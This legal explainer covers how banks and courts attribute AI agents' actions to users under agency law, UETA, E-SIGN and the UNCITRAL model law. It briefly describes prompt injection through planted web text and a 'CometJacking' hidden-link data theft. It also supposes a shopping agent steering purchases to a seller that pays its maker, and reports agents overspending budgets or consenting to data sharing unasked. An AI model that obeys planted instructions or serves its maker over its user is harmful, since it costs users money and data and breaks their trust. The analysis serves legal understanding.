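# Legal authority and identity verification for AI agents that deal with institutions

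## What has to be settled when software acts for someone at an institution?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as logging in to websites, sending payments, filling in forms and writing to other people. Individuals and companies now use AI agents for errands that used to need a person at a counter or a keyboard. About 37% of AI "power users" already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), though that figure covers enthusiasts, not the general public. Most of these errands eventually reach a bank, a merchant, a court, a tax office or a public registry. The institution must then decide whether to treat what the software did as a person's act, and if so whose, a step known in law as attribution.

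Suppose Ruth gives the AI agent on her laptop a single instruction to pay her $120 electricity bill, move her savings to "a better account", and prepare her tax return. These are similar chores to her but quite different to the institutions. The bill has a fixed amount and a known payee, so little can go wrong beyond paying it twice or paying the wrong company. "A better account" leaves nearly everything open, including whether Ruth cares more about interest or quick access to her money, and whether she would accept a bank she has never used. The tax return is a set of factual statements made to a government office in her name, and her request to prepare it may or may not include sending it.

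### The four questions

For each errand the institution faces the same questions:

1. Who is the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom the software acts?
2. Is this software really her agent?
3. Does her permission cover this particular act?
4. If it does not, who bears the loss?

A bank can know the answer to one of these questions without knowing the answer to the next. It may be certain that the account belongs to Ruth but not know whether the program giving instructions is hers or a thief's. Even if it knows the program is hers, it may not know whether she agreed to this transfer.

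People in banking have arrived at much the same list. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told a conference that banks need to confirm that they have the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, an American Banker article, reports her remarks and also raises the question of who bears the loss. Her distinction between permission and intention is useful. Suppose Ruth has told her agent that it may pay household bills of up to $200, and it mistakenly sends $120 to her old electricity supplier. The amount is within the limit, but she didn't intend that payment. Whether she permitted it depends on how one reads her instruction.

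*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a public register of AI agents, has a longer list. It adds whether the principal has legal capacity (a child, for instance, cannot enter certain transactions), what rights and duties follow from the act, and whether anyone can enforce them. It also stresses that courts settle such matters slowly and afterwards, while the software acts at once. Ruth's bank may have seconds to decide whether to release her savings, but a judge could face the same four questions a year later, with evidence the bank never had.

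### Principals, legal agents and authority

The law of agency is a long-established set of rules for people who act for others. In the United States it is mostly judge-made, and courts often turn to a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and scholars, excerpted in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows assent that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other person agrees to do so. The person or organisation acting for the principal is a legal agent, such as an estate agent selling a house or an employee ordering stock for a shop. The term "AI agent" describes only what a program does, not its legal position.

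A legal agent can commit the principal to a deal because the agent has authority. Actual authority is power that the principal has given, in words or by conduct. An agent has it when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that she wants the act done, so it extends to details she never mentioned. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who sends an agent to post a document, with a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m. the next day. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with a recent record of problems has probably stayed within his authority. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded it and would have to pay the extra $50 himself. Ruth's "better account" is the same type of instruction, but it leaves out much more.

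Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. A company that gives an employee the title of vice-president and a matching business card may have to honour a contract he signs, even if it had privately told him not to sign it.

Apparent authority must trace back to the principal, a requirement that is easy to miss. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, illustrate apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may buy for the bar. Under the American Law Institute's wording, her own assurance would not be enough. The distributor would have to point to something the owner did, such as making her the manager. Similarly, if a program announces that it is acting for Ruth, her bank can rely very little on that announcement alone.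 If Ruth had registered the program with the bank, the bank could rely on the registration.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Suppose Ruth tells the bank in January to accept the program's instructions, then orders the program to stop in March but forgets to tell the bank. The program no longer has her permission, but the bank may still be entitled to act on its instructions if it reasonably believes that it does.

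Apparent authority looks easier to apply to software than actual authority, in at least one respect. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, while apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes. It is unclear what a program could "reasonably believe" in the legal sense, but courts regularly decide what a bank reasonably believed.

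A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then counts as if the agent had held actual authority from the start. If Ruth finds that the software has moved her savings into a one-year deposit she never asked for, checks the terms and decides to keep it, she may have ratified the move. She must know the material facts first. A general remark that she is happy with whatever the software does would normally be too vague.

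A court might attribute the payment to Ruth without relying on agency law, by treating the program as her tool, like a standing order she set up in her banking app. The payment would then be her own act, and the court would not need to ask whether an agent had authority.

### Why the software cannot be the legal agent

A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies qualify, but they act through people, and directors can face personal liability for what they do on a company's behalf. Blycha and colleagues note that no AI system has this status. The nearest cases are organisations that run partly on code, which can register as legal entities in places such as Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, but the status belongs to the organisation and not to its software.

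So a program cannot serve as a legal agent. It cannot give the assent that creates an agency relationship. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that it also cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. Programming it to behave dutifully does not place it under an enforceable duty, and even if a claimant won a judgment against it, there would be no assets to collect. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents can still engage in conduct that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it, whatever their legal classification.

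This matters to institutions because a human agent's liability protects both the principal and third parties. An agent who exceeds his authority is liable to the principal for the resulting loss, and a third party who suffers a loss can sue him for claiming authority he lacked. Riedl and Desai conclude that the third party therefore does not have to verify authority. That seems too strong, since banks routinely ask to see a power of attorney, but the agent's liability does make dealing with him safer. If Ruth's nephew had moved her savings without permission, Ruth and the bank could each have pursued him for their losses. If a program moves them without permission, the loss has to fall on Ruth, the bank or a company behind the software.

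The company that operates an AI agent may itself be the customer's legal agent. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer could try to establish this in court, and that the court would look at the terms she accepted and how she set up the software. This is difficult because several parties shape what the program does. One firm may train the model, another host it and a third build the product, all before the user types anything.

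An outsider cannot easily tell whom a program acts for. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that a traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent for a cheap seat is at best a third party dealing with the airline's representative. By the same reasoning, if Ruth put her savings question to her bank's chatbot, the chatbot would be acting for the bank. Her own software may also serve someone else's interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did that would breach the duty of loyalty, the obligation to act only for the principal's benefit. A program that steered Ruth's savings towards a bank paying its maker a commission would raise the same problem, except that the program owes her no such duty.

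### Identity, login and permission

When an instruction arrives, an institution's computer systems start by running checks, not by applying the law of agency. People often blur three of these checks in everyday speech, but the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes guidelines on digital identity, distinguishes them.

Identity verification means confirming that a person holds the identity she claims. Ruth's bank did this when she opened her account, by comparing her with her documents. Authentication happens at each login, when the user proves that she possesses and controls something tied to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation is permission for a particular act. A computer system usually grants it automatically, for example because a transfer is within the account's daily limit. Such a transfer has the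 bank's permission, but the limit doesn't show whether Ruth gave hers.

A correct password settles only authentication. It shows that whoever entered it had control of the password. The bank then assumes that this person was Ruth, because it checked her documents years ago, and that she wanted everything that was done in the session. Fraud aside, those assumptions used to be fairly safe, since the person at the keyboard was normally the customer. They are no longer safe when Ruth gives her password to an AI agent, even though no fraud is involved. On the panel that American Banker covered, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had made working agents in about ten minutes. He said he did not expect Truist's systems to notice that anyone other than himself was active in the account.

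More sophisticated technical keys, such as access tokens, have a similar limit. Programs often connect to one another with these tokens, which are strings of data that a system issues and later recognises. Blycha and colleagues write that tokens establish that a program may connect and what it can technically do, but do not carry the legal documents that define its authority. A token might let Ruth's agent move her entire savings balance when she had agreed to move only half.

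### Three ways for an AI agent to reach an institution

How much an institution can find out depends heavily on how the software gets access. The simplest way is through the user's own login. Ruth gives the agent her username and password, and it uses the bank's website as she would. This requires no cooperation from the bank, and the agent can do nearly anything she can. Software that uses her device, internet address and password looks like Ruth to the bank. The bank is not relying on an agent's authority, because it may not know there is an agent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity is directed by the user, and that one executive described struggling to tell an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue. Most banks' guidelines require customers to log in themselves, and several large US banks moved to restrict outside agents in October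 2026.

The agent can instead use a data or payment interface, a channel that the institution builds for other software and whose permissions it controls. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already read customers' balances this way but cannot move money. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars third-party AI agents from logging in to customer accounts but still lets customers grant read-only access through certain data-sharing providers. Read-only access would let Ruth's agent compare savings rates against her balance and collect the interest figures for her tax return, but not pay the electricity bill. An interface can also carry payments. Ward noted that corporate treasury systems already give software limited and logged authority to move money. The institution at least knows that it is dealing with a program and can cap what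 the program does, though a cap only roughly reflects what the customer wanted.

The remaining way is to give the agent its own credential, so that the institution can tell it apart from both Ruth and an anonymous app. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, lets approved agents make card transactions. The brokerage Robinhood has tried a related approach, giving the agent a separate account with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. Its terms place on the customer "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". A fuller version would be a delegation credential, a digitally signed statement that a named principal lets a given AI agent do specified things for a specified time. Ruth's might allow one payment of $120 to one electricity company before Friday.

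The standards for this are unfinished. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how systems should handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone. The project they outline would begin with agents that companies run in their own systems, where control is easier. External agents from untrusted sources, which to Ruth's bank would include the program on her laptop, would come later.

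## Is a person bound by a contract that their AI agent makes?

A person is usually bound by a contract that their AI agent makes. If Ruth's AI agent accepts a bank's terms while carrying out her instructions, most legal systems have a way to treat the contract as hers, even if she never read it. Courts can treat the program as a tool, so that whatever it sends out is Ruth's own act, or they can borrow rules from the law of agency and ask whether the program stayed within the authority she gave it. The two approaches give the same answer in ordinary cases but may differ when the program does something she did not want.

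Of Ruth's three errands, only the savings one clearly involves a new contract. The electricity payment is owed under a contract she already has, and a tax return is not a contract. Suppose the program picks a bank she has never used and applies for a one-year deposit with a penalty for early withdrawal. The bank's website displays the terms, the program ticks "I agree", and the bank's computer accepts the application. No one on either side reads the terms or the application. A month later Ruth needs the money and says she never agreed to lock it away.

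### The program as a tool

The American Law Institute's summary of agency law supports the tool view. It requires a legal agent to be a person and to assent to the role, which rules out software. Its commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had failed. The commentary describes the law as it stood in 2006, so it does not rule out a later change.

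This view is simple to apply because a court only has to ask whose tool the program was. In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a lapsed policy to cover a date on which the driver had already had an accident. A US federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that a computer follows the directions of the people who program it, so the error was the insurer's own.

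That reasoning fits Ruth less well. The insurer controlled the rules its computer followed, whereas Ruth wrote one sentence, and a model that other people had trained chose the bank and the length of the deposit. It is still reasonable to argue that she should bear the risk, because she chose to use an unpredictable tool and would have kept any benefit. But that doesn't show that she agreed to a one-year deposit in any ordinary sense.

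### Borrowing from the law of agency

A court could accept that the program is not a legal agent and still use agency rules by analogy. This would mainly help with vague instructions. If Ruth had asked her nephew to find "a better account", his authority would have covered whatever he reasonably believed she wanted. A judge could similarly ask what a sensible person would have done with the instruction she gave the program. If she had mentioned needing the money in the spring, a one-year deposit would probably fall outside that instruction. If the court instead treats the program as a tool, the application is hers whether or not it fits what she asked for, and she has to rely on other law, such as the law of mistake.

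The analogy works badly when the program fills in the form as if it were Ruth, because the bank doesn't know an agent is involved and so can't have relied on its apparent authority. If a court applied agency rules strictly, the bank might have no contract and, because no human agent exceeded his authority, nobody to sue for the loss. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the program as Ruth's tool.

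Another difficulty is whether a person should be treated as knowing what their AI agent has processed. The law generally treats a principal as knowing what their legal agent learns in the course of the work. By analogy, Ruth would "know" about the withdrawal penalty because her program had processed the page that described it. That is hard on someone who never saw the page, but the opposite rule would let people claim ignorance of inconvenient terms by leaving the reading to software.

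The analogy to a human agent is more convincing where the bank has knowingly agreed to deal with a program. If Ruth had registered the program with the bank with a limit of $5,000, the bank would have little reason to object if a court treated that limit like a limit on a human agent's authority.

### What UETA settles

The main US statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which writes model laws for the states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted a version of it. It is meant to stop courts from rejecting transactions merely because they are electronic. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. The drafters left the ordinary rules of contract law in place, writing that UETA is "NOT a general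 contracting statute".

Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to records or performances "without review or action by an individual". Ruth's program fits this definition. If she had checked the application and ticked the box herself, the transaction would still count as automated because nobody at the bank reviewed its side of the deal.

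The National Conference's drafters adopted the tool view in their official comment on the definition. They wrote that someone who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, since the tool has "no independent volition of its own". They assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs able to learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. They said that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise such abilities. The comment does not explain what this should mean for the user. A court could read it as confirming that AI agents are covered, or as permission to rethink the comparison with tools.

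Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. According to the drafters' comment, the intention that contract law requires comes from how the machine is programmed and used. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* shows the same wording in force as state law.

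This takes away Ruth's simplest defence, that no human read the terms. But section 14 provides only that a contract *may* result. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and section 14 does not establish that this program was acting for Ruth.

Section 9 covers attribution. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which can be proved with any kind of evidence. This rule is nearly circular, but the comment helps a little by explaining that a person's acts include those of her human agents and of her electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". In one of its examples, a person's computer is programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set parameters, and the purchase order is attributed to that person.

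The comment adds that the rule prevents anyone from attributing a record to the machine instead of the person "operating or programing" it. In 1999 the same business would often have done both. With Ruth's agent, the maker did the programming and may run the software on its own servers, while Ruth only typed an instruction. The comment doesn't explain how to decide whether the record should be attributed to Ruth or to the maker.

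One passage in the drafters' introduction to UETA says that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user", but another leaves attribution to law outside the Act. The best way to reconcile them is probably to let other law determine whether the machine was acting for the user and, once someone has shown that it was, to treat lack of human review as no defence.

Ruth's tick in the "I agree" box raises a similar problem. Section 2(8) of UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign". The program cannot supply that intent, so the bank would have to infer it from Ruth's decision to send the program to open an account. UETA also lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's automated system.

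### E-SIGN's condition

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Govinfo, the US government's official publishing service, provides the text in *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. The clause on electronic agents is section 7001(h) of title 15 of the US Code. Some secondary sources cite section 7001(e), but that section is about keeping accurate copies of contracts.

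Under section 7001(h), a court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The court can still refuse to enforce the contract for another reason, such as fraud. The bank cannot rely on the clause until it has shown that the program's action counts as Ruth's.

The Act does not define "attributable", but section 7006 does define "electronic agent". That definition is nearly the same as UETA's, but specifies that no individual reviews or acts "at the time of the action or response". A user who sets limits beforehand or reviews the results each evening is therefore still using an electronic agent.

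State law can also replace E-SIGN's rules in many cases. Under section 7002, a state that adopts the official 1999 version of UETA can apply UETA's rules instead of section 7001's in matters of state law. Ruth's bank would then again have to decide under section 9 of UETA whether the agent's action was "the act of the person". Neither statute provides a test for deciding when a program's action is its user's act.

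### How a court could fill the gap

The bank would have the burden of proof if it wanted to hold Ruth to the deposit. The party seeking to enforce an online agreement must show that the parties properly formed it under state law. The National Consumer Law Center's guide *Challenging Electronic Assent* cites *Kauders v Uber*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts considered a sign-up screen.

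The bank would probably start with its security records. Section 9 of UETA allows evidence of how well a security procedure worked, and the drafters mention PINs and cryptographic keys as ways to link a person to a record. A weak procedure still counts as evidence, but carries less weight. Such records might show that the application came from Ruth's laptop, which would help to rule out a hacker, but not whether she had asked the program to open an account or only to compare rates.

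To decide what Ruth intended, the court would need her instruction and the settings she chose. If intention comes from the "programing and use" of the machine, as the drafters wrote, her message telling the program to move her savings is the best evidence of how she was using it. If she had only asked for a list of good savings rates, the evidence that she intended to move her money would be much weaker. The bank is unlikely to have seen what she wrote, so it may depend on Ruth or the software's maker to produce it.

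A court could also ask how the application looked to the bank. Contract law generally judges agreement by outward conduct, so a person who appears to accept an offer cannot usually rely on an unspoken reservation. But the conduct must be Ruth's. If a stranger applied using her stolen details, the application could look genuine and still not bind her. The bank therefore needs some link between Ruth and the program before it can rely on how the application looked. Her decision to install the program, give it her details and send it to look for an account would be a strong link.

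Ruth may also have an earlier agreement with her existing bank under which anything done with her login counts as her act, and section 9(b) of UETA requires courts to consider such an agreement when deciding the effect of a record. The new bank is in a weaker position. If its only such clause is in the terms that the program accepted, it would be using the disputed contract to prove that the contract exists.

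If Ruth read the confirmation email, understood the penalty and then added money to the deposit, a court could find that she had adopted the contract, whether or not the original application bound her. Otherwise, I expect most US courts would hold her to a deposit that fell within her instruction to move the money. *Quoine v B2C2* and *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the best-known foreign cases on automated dealings, are of limited help because they concern systems that businesses had deployed.

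### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can enact and adapt. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. The text and its official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) go further on attribution than the US statutes do.

Much like section 14 of UETA, Article 5 bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human being reviewed it. The definition of an automated system expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, which may produce different outputs from the same input, so Ruth could not argue that the law covers only simple ordering machines.

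Article 7 provides a test for attribution, which UETA lacks. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the purpose of the contract and the usual practice in the trade.

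Most of these point to Ruth. She set the program to work, and the savings and interest are hers. The maker has more control over how the program operates, but it wasn't seeking an account for itself. The test works better here than UETA's reference to the person "operating or programing" the machine because UNCITRAL's 2024 text allows for systems that third parties run and the contracting parties barely control. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that the parties programmed or operated their own systems.

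Ruth also cannot deny attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes a narrow exception. The bank could not rely on the program's action if Ruth could not reasonably have expected it and the bank knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. A one-year deposit is a fairly ordinary result of a search for a better interest rate, and nothing on the application form would have alerted the bank, so she would probably meet neither condition.

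The model law leaves several matters to other rules. Article 7 links an output to a person but does not determine liability. It also provides no way to verify who sent a message, so it would not by itself expose a thief using Ruth's name. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish what a user knew or intended when her system acted, but left the question to judges. Agency law and consumer protection law still apply.

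Adoption of the 2024 model law is hard to measure. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of national enactments, issued on 1 September, has no column for it, so the overview cannot show whether any country has enacted it. There are signs of interest. According to *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, the Commonwealth has drafted a model law to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

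Mauritius's *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* deletes the term "electronic agent" from the country's law and introduces "automated message system". It protects contracts that such systems form without human review, but it adds no rule like Article 7. The amendments take effect only on dates that the government proclaims.

### South Africa, India and England

Under section 20 of South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act 2002, a party who uses an electronic agent to form an agreement is presumed to be bound by its terms, whether or not she reviewed them. Ruth would start from a worse position there than in the United States, where the bank must first establish that the application was her act. In South Africa, the bank would still have to show that she was using the program.

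The same section also gives Ruth a possible way out. A party who interacts with an electronic agent is not bound unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed the terms before the agreement was formed. Ruth could invoke this rule because the bank's own system is an electronic agent. She would probably lose if the terms were on an ordinary web page that she could have opened. She would have a better case if the two programs had settled the terms in a fraction of a second without showing them to anyone. Section 14 of UETA and Article 5 of the UNCITRAL model law would still allow a contract on those facts.

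India has no equivalent rule for electronic agents. Its Information Technology Act 2000 prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because the parties made it electronically, but does not mention contracts made without human review. The Indian Contract Act 1872 defines an agent as a person, which excludes software. Section 11 of the 2000 Act attributes a record to its originator if it came from an information system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically".

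These words reflect UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. UNCITRAL lists India and South Africa among the countries that have enacted it. The words suit a company that commissions its own ordering system. Ruth could object that she programmed nothing and that the maker built its product for the general public. A court might answer that her instruction was a kind of programming, or that she was the originator because she caused the message to be sent. I think the bank would probably win, but it would have to rely on a strained reading of the words, which would be unnecessary under Article 7.

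England has no general statute on contracts made by software, and its courts apply ordinary contract law. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), the High Court accepted that insurers could make contracts through an automated system with no human involved at the time, but rejected the idea that the system itself could be an agent. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could also accommodate "smart" contracts, in which computer code performs some or all of the obligations.

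An English judge would therefore ask whether Ruth, judged objectively, had agreed to the deposit. If she had given the program her details and let it act, and the application looked normal, the judge would probably find that she had. She would not face the South African presumption, but she would also have no specific right to object that the terms had gone by too fast for anyone to read.

### Does the word "agent" mislead?

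US statutes call the program an "electronic agent", but the drafters of UETA insist that it is a tool. Scholars who study AI agents think the wording matters. People expect an agent to be loyal, and the position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the label encourages users to rely on a duty that the software does not owe them.

Riedl and Desai find the comparison with agency law more useful. They argue that computer scientists have worked hard on getting programs to follow incomplete instructions, but have given much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders a program deals with. They think agency law shows what designers still need to build. Building it might make programs behave better, but if the design failed, Ruth would still have no claim against the program for disloyalty.

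The lack of a duty would harm Ruth most if the bank had secretly paid the program's maker a commission for the deposit. If a human agent had taken that payment, she could usually claim it from him, and in many legal systems she could also cancel the contract because the bank had taken part in his breach of duty. With a program, she would need to show that the maker owed her a duty or find another ground, such as deception. Until she did, the deposit contract could bind her.

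Some lawmakers now avoid the word "agent". Besides the change in Mauritius, UNCITRAL's drafters chose "automated system" and left out "autonomous" and "decision" to avoid suggesting that software has a will of its own. This makes the statutes clearer but is unlikely to change what Ruth expects, since she will have learned the word "agent" from the company that sold her the software.

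## What if the AI agent makes a mistake or goes beyond its instructions?

A contract the agent makes usually still binds the user. Courts rarely undo a contract because one side made a mistake unless the other side knew, or should have known, about it. A bank or shop that receives a normal-looking order through its website seldom has any reason to suspect a mistake. The user has a better chance of getting out of the contract if the agent broke a limit that the other side knew about, or if a stranger had taken control of the agent.

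Such errors may be common. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a study in which AI agents shopped online for a mobile phone. The agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and this rate approached 20% when the budget was mid-range.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose Ruth tells her program to move some of her savings to "a better account", but no more than $5,000. It might choose an account she dislikes, or move $8,000 despite the limit. It might misread an interest rate of 3.4% as 4.3%. Or it might visit a comparison website where a stranger has hidden instructions for AI agents to open an account at a particular bank.

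The table shows whether her contract with the new bank would probably stand, assuming that the bank did not know about the error. The column on apparent authority also assumes that Ruth had registered the program with that bank without mentioning a limit. If she had not done this or something similar, the bank could not rely on apparent authority.

| What went wrong | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Program as a tool |
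|---|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction filled in badly | Stands if the choice was a reasonable reading | Stands | Stands |
| Clear limit ignored | Fails, at least above the limit | Stands | Stands |
| Factual error | Usually stands | Stands | Stands |
| Text planted by a stranger | Stands if the text only misinformed the program, fails if it gave the program new orders | Probably stands | Uncertain if the stranger took control |

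A poor choice can still be authorised. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a hotel room in New York City for a conference. The conference is in lower Manhattan, but the agent books a room in Queens because it is cheaper. A human assistant who did this would have acted within their authority, since the instruction left the choice of hotel to them. The user could complain to the assistant but would still have to pay the hotel.

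When an agent agrees to something extra, it is harder to tell whether a vague instruction covered it. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, an article in a software vendor's magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed to share the user's data for personalised advertising, because it concluded that the site required this. TinyFish argues that nobody had authorised the data sharing. A request to subscribe arguably covers whatever steps the subscription requires, but a careful human assistant would probably have asked first.

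Scholars disagree about whether vague instructions can support a contract. Gilbert + Tobin quotes Lauren Scholz's argument that such instructions do not show enough intention to found a contractual promise. Oliver argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is openly offering to accept whatever terms it agrees to. A problem with Scholz's view is that a user who gave careless instructions could escape a contract more easily than one who gave careful ones. Oliver's view avoids this problem, but it would hold Ruth to the $8,000 deposit even if she had told the bank about her limit.

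The approaches differ most on the ignored limit. Ruth's program had no actual authority to move $8,000. It would also lack apparent authority if she had told the bank about the $5,000 limit when she registered the program, but not if she had entered the limit only into the program. On the tool view, a private limit that fails to work is a fault in Ruth's own equipment.

An AI agent's factual errors seldom affect its authority, because it is still doing the job it was given. Stern and Greenwood imagine a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and whose agent books her a trip to Paris, France. She authorised it to book travel, so the booking is within its authority even though the destination is wrong. If she can get out of the booking, it will be under the law of mistake.

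The effect of planted text depends largely on whether it contained false information or orders. If it gave a false interest rate, Ruth's program was like a human assistant who had believed a lie but was still acting for her. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of presentation slides, describes an attack of the second kind called "CometJacking", in which someone hides instructions in a link so that a single click makes the user's AI steal her data. If hidden orders made the program open an account that Ruth had never asked for, the stranger was acting more like a thief with her password. She could argue that the application was not her act, but the bank would answer that she had chosen to use a program that strangers could redirect.

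According to TinyFish, a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final text doesn't list these defences, so Ruth would have to rely on UETA's general attribution rule or its section on errors.

### UETA's error rule

Section 10(2) of UETA was written for human slips. Suppose Ruth is shopping on a website herself and orders 100 mugs when she wants 10. If the shop's automated system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order, provided that she meets three conditions:

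1. When she learns of the error, she promptly tells the shop about it and says that she did not intend to be bound.
2. She takes reasonable steps to return the mugs, or to destroy them if the shop asks her to.
3. She has not used the mugs or received any benefit from them.

The third condition is strict. According to the drafters' comment, someone who has received information has already benefited from access to it, even if she gives it back. A buyer also loses the right to cancel if what she received has changed in value before she could return it. But the shop cannot remove the right through its terms and conditions. The *Maine Revised Statutes* include the same protection in that state's enacted version.

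Commentators disagree about whether the rule would help if Ruth's own AI agent had ordered the 100 mugs. Stern and Greenwood write that customers can reverse a transaction if their agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an article by the US policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, takes a similar view. Proskauer suggests only that section 10 may be relevant to misunderstood prompts and invented facts.

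The wording of section 10(2) favours a narrow reading, because it covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. In their comment, the drafters limit this to human error and treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls under other rules. Ruth could reply that UETA elsewhere treats her program's acts as her own, so its errors should be hers as well. The argument from consistency is reasonable, but the drafters considered machine errors and left them out of this rule.

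Another difficulty with the broad reading is that section 10(2) concerns safeguards in the other party's system. If the shop displayed a confirmation page and Ruth's program clicked past it, the shop had probably provided the safeguard expected of it. It would be odd for the shop to lose the sale because the maker of Ruth's program, a company it may never have heard of, had failed to add a confirmation step. The rule fits better when the shop supplies the AI agent, because Ruth is then a human being dealing with someone else's system. If she mistypes her instruction, she may be able to cancel.

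A confirmation step in Ruth's own program still matters because if the program showed her the order and she approved it, she would find it hard to say later that she had not authorised it. Stern and Greenwood say that a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably ratified the transaction. Proskauer warns that people who grow used to these tools may approve purchases without checking them carefully.

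Section 10(1) covers machine errors only where the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect them. Suppose Ruth and her bank agree that both sides will check a confirmation code for any transfer above $1,000. Her program follows the procedure, but the bank skips its check, which would have caught an error in the amount. Ruth could then avoid the effect of the error. Few consumers have such an agreement with a shop they are using for the first time.

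A business could lose the right to reject a contract its AI agent made by mistake if it carries on as normal. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that requires the company to cover certain losses its suppliers suffer. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices. The company says it didn't know about the clause, but a court might find that it ratified the contracts by taking the benefits and choosing not to look at the terms.

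### The ordinary law of mistake

Where section 10's special rules do not apply, UETA leaves errors to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual US test for mistake, from the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the person who made it. That person must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (extremely unfair).

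The traveller to Paris would easily meet the first two requirements, but a hotel in France has no reason to be surprised by a booking from an American. Stern and Greenwood ask what would happen if the program had added a note saying that she was coming for the conference in Paris, Texas. The note would have given the hotel a clue to the mistake, at least if a member of staff read it.

They also ask whether AI agents are now so well known to misread instructions that people accept the risk by using them. The phone-buying study gives sellers some support for that argument. If agents exceed their budgets one time in ten, a user can hardly call an overspend unexpected. But the same evidence could count against a seller that designs its website to profit from these errors.

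Knowledge is easier to prove when someone has deliberately tricked the software. Gilbert + Tobin describes how a US user got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car. He would struggle to claim that he believed the dealer meant it. In most cases, though, the seller's system processes an order that looks like any other, and it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine.

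### Quoine v B2C2

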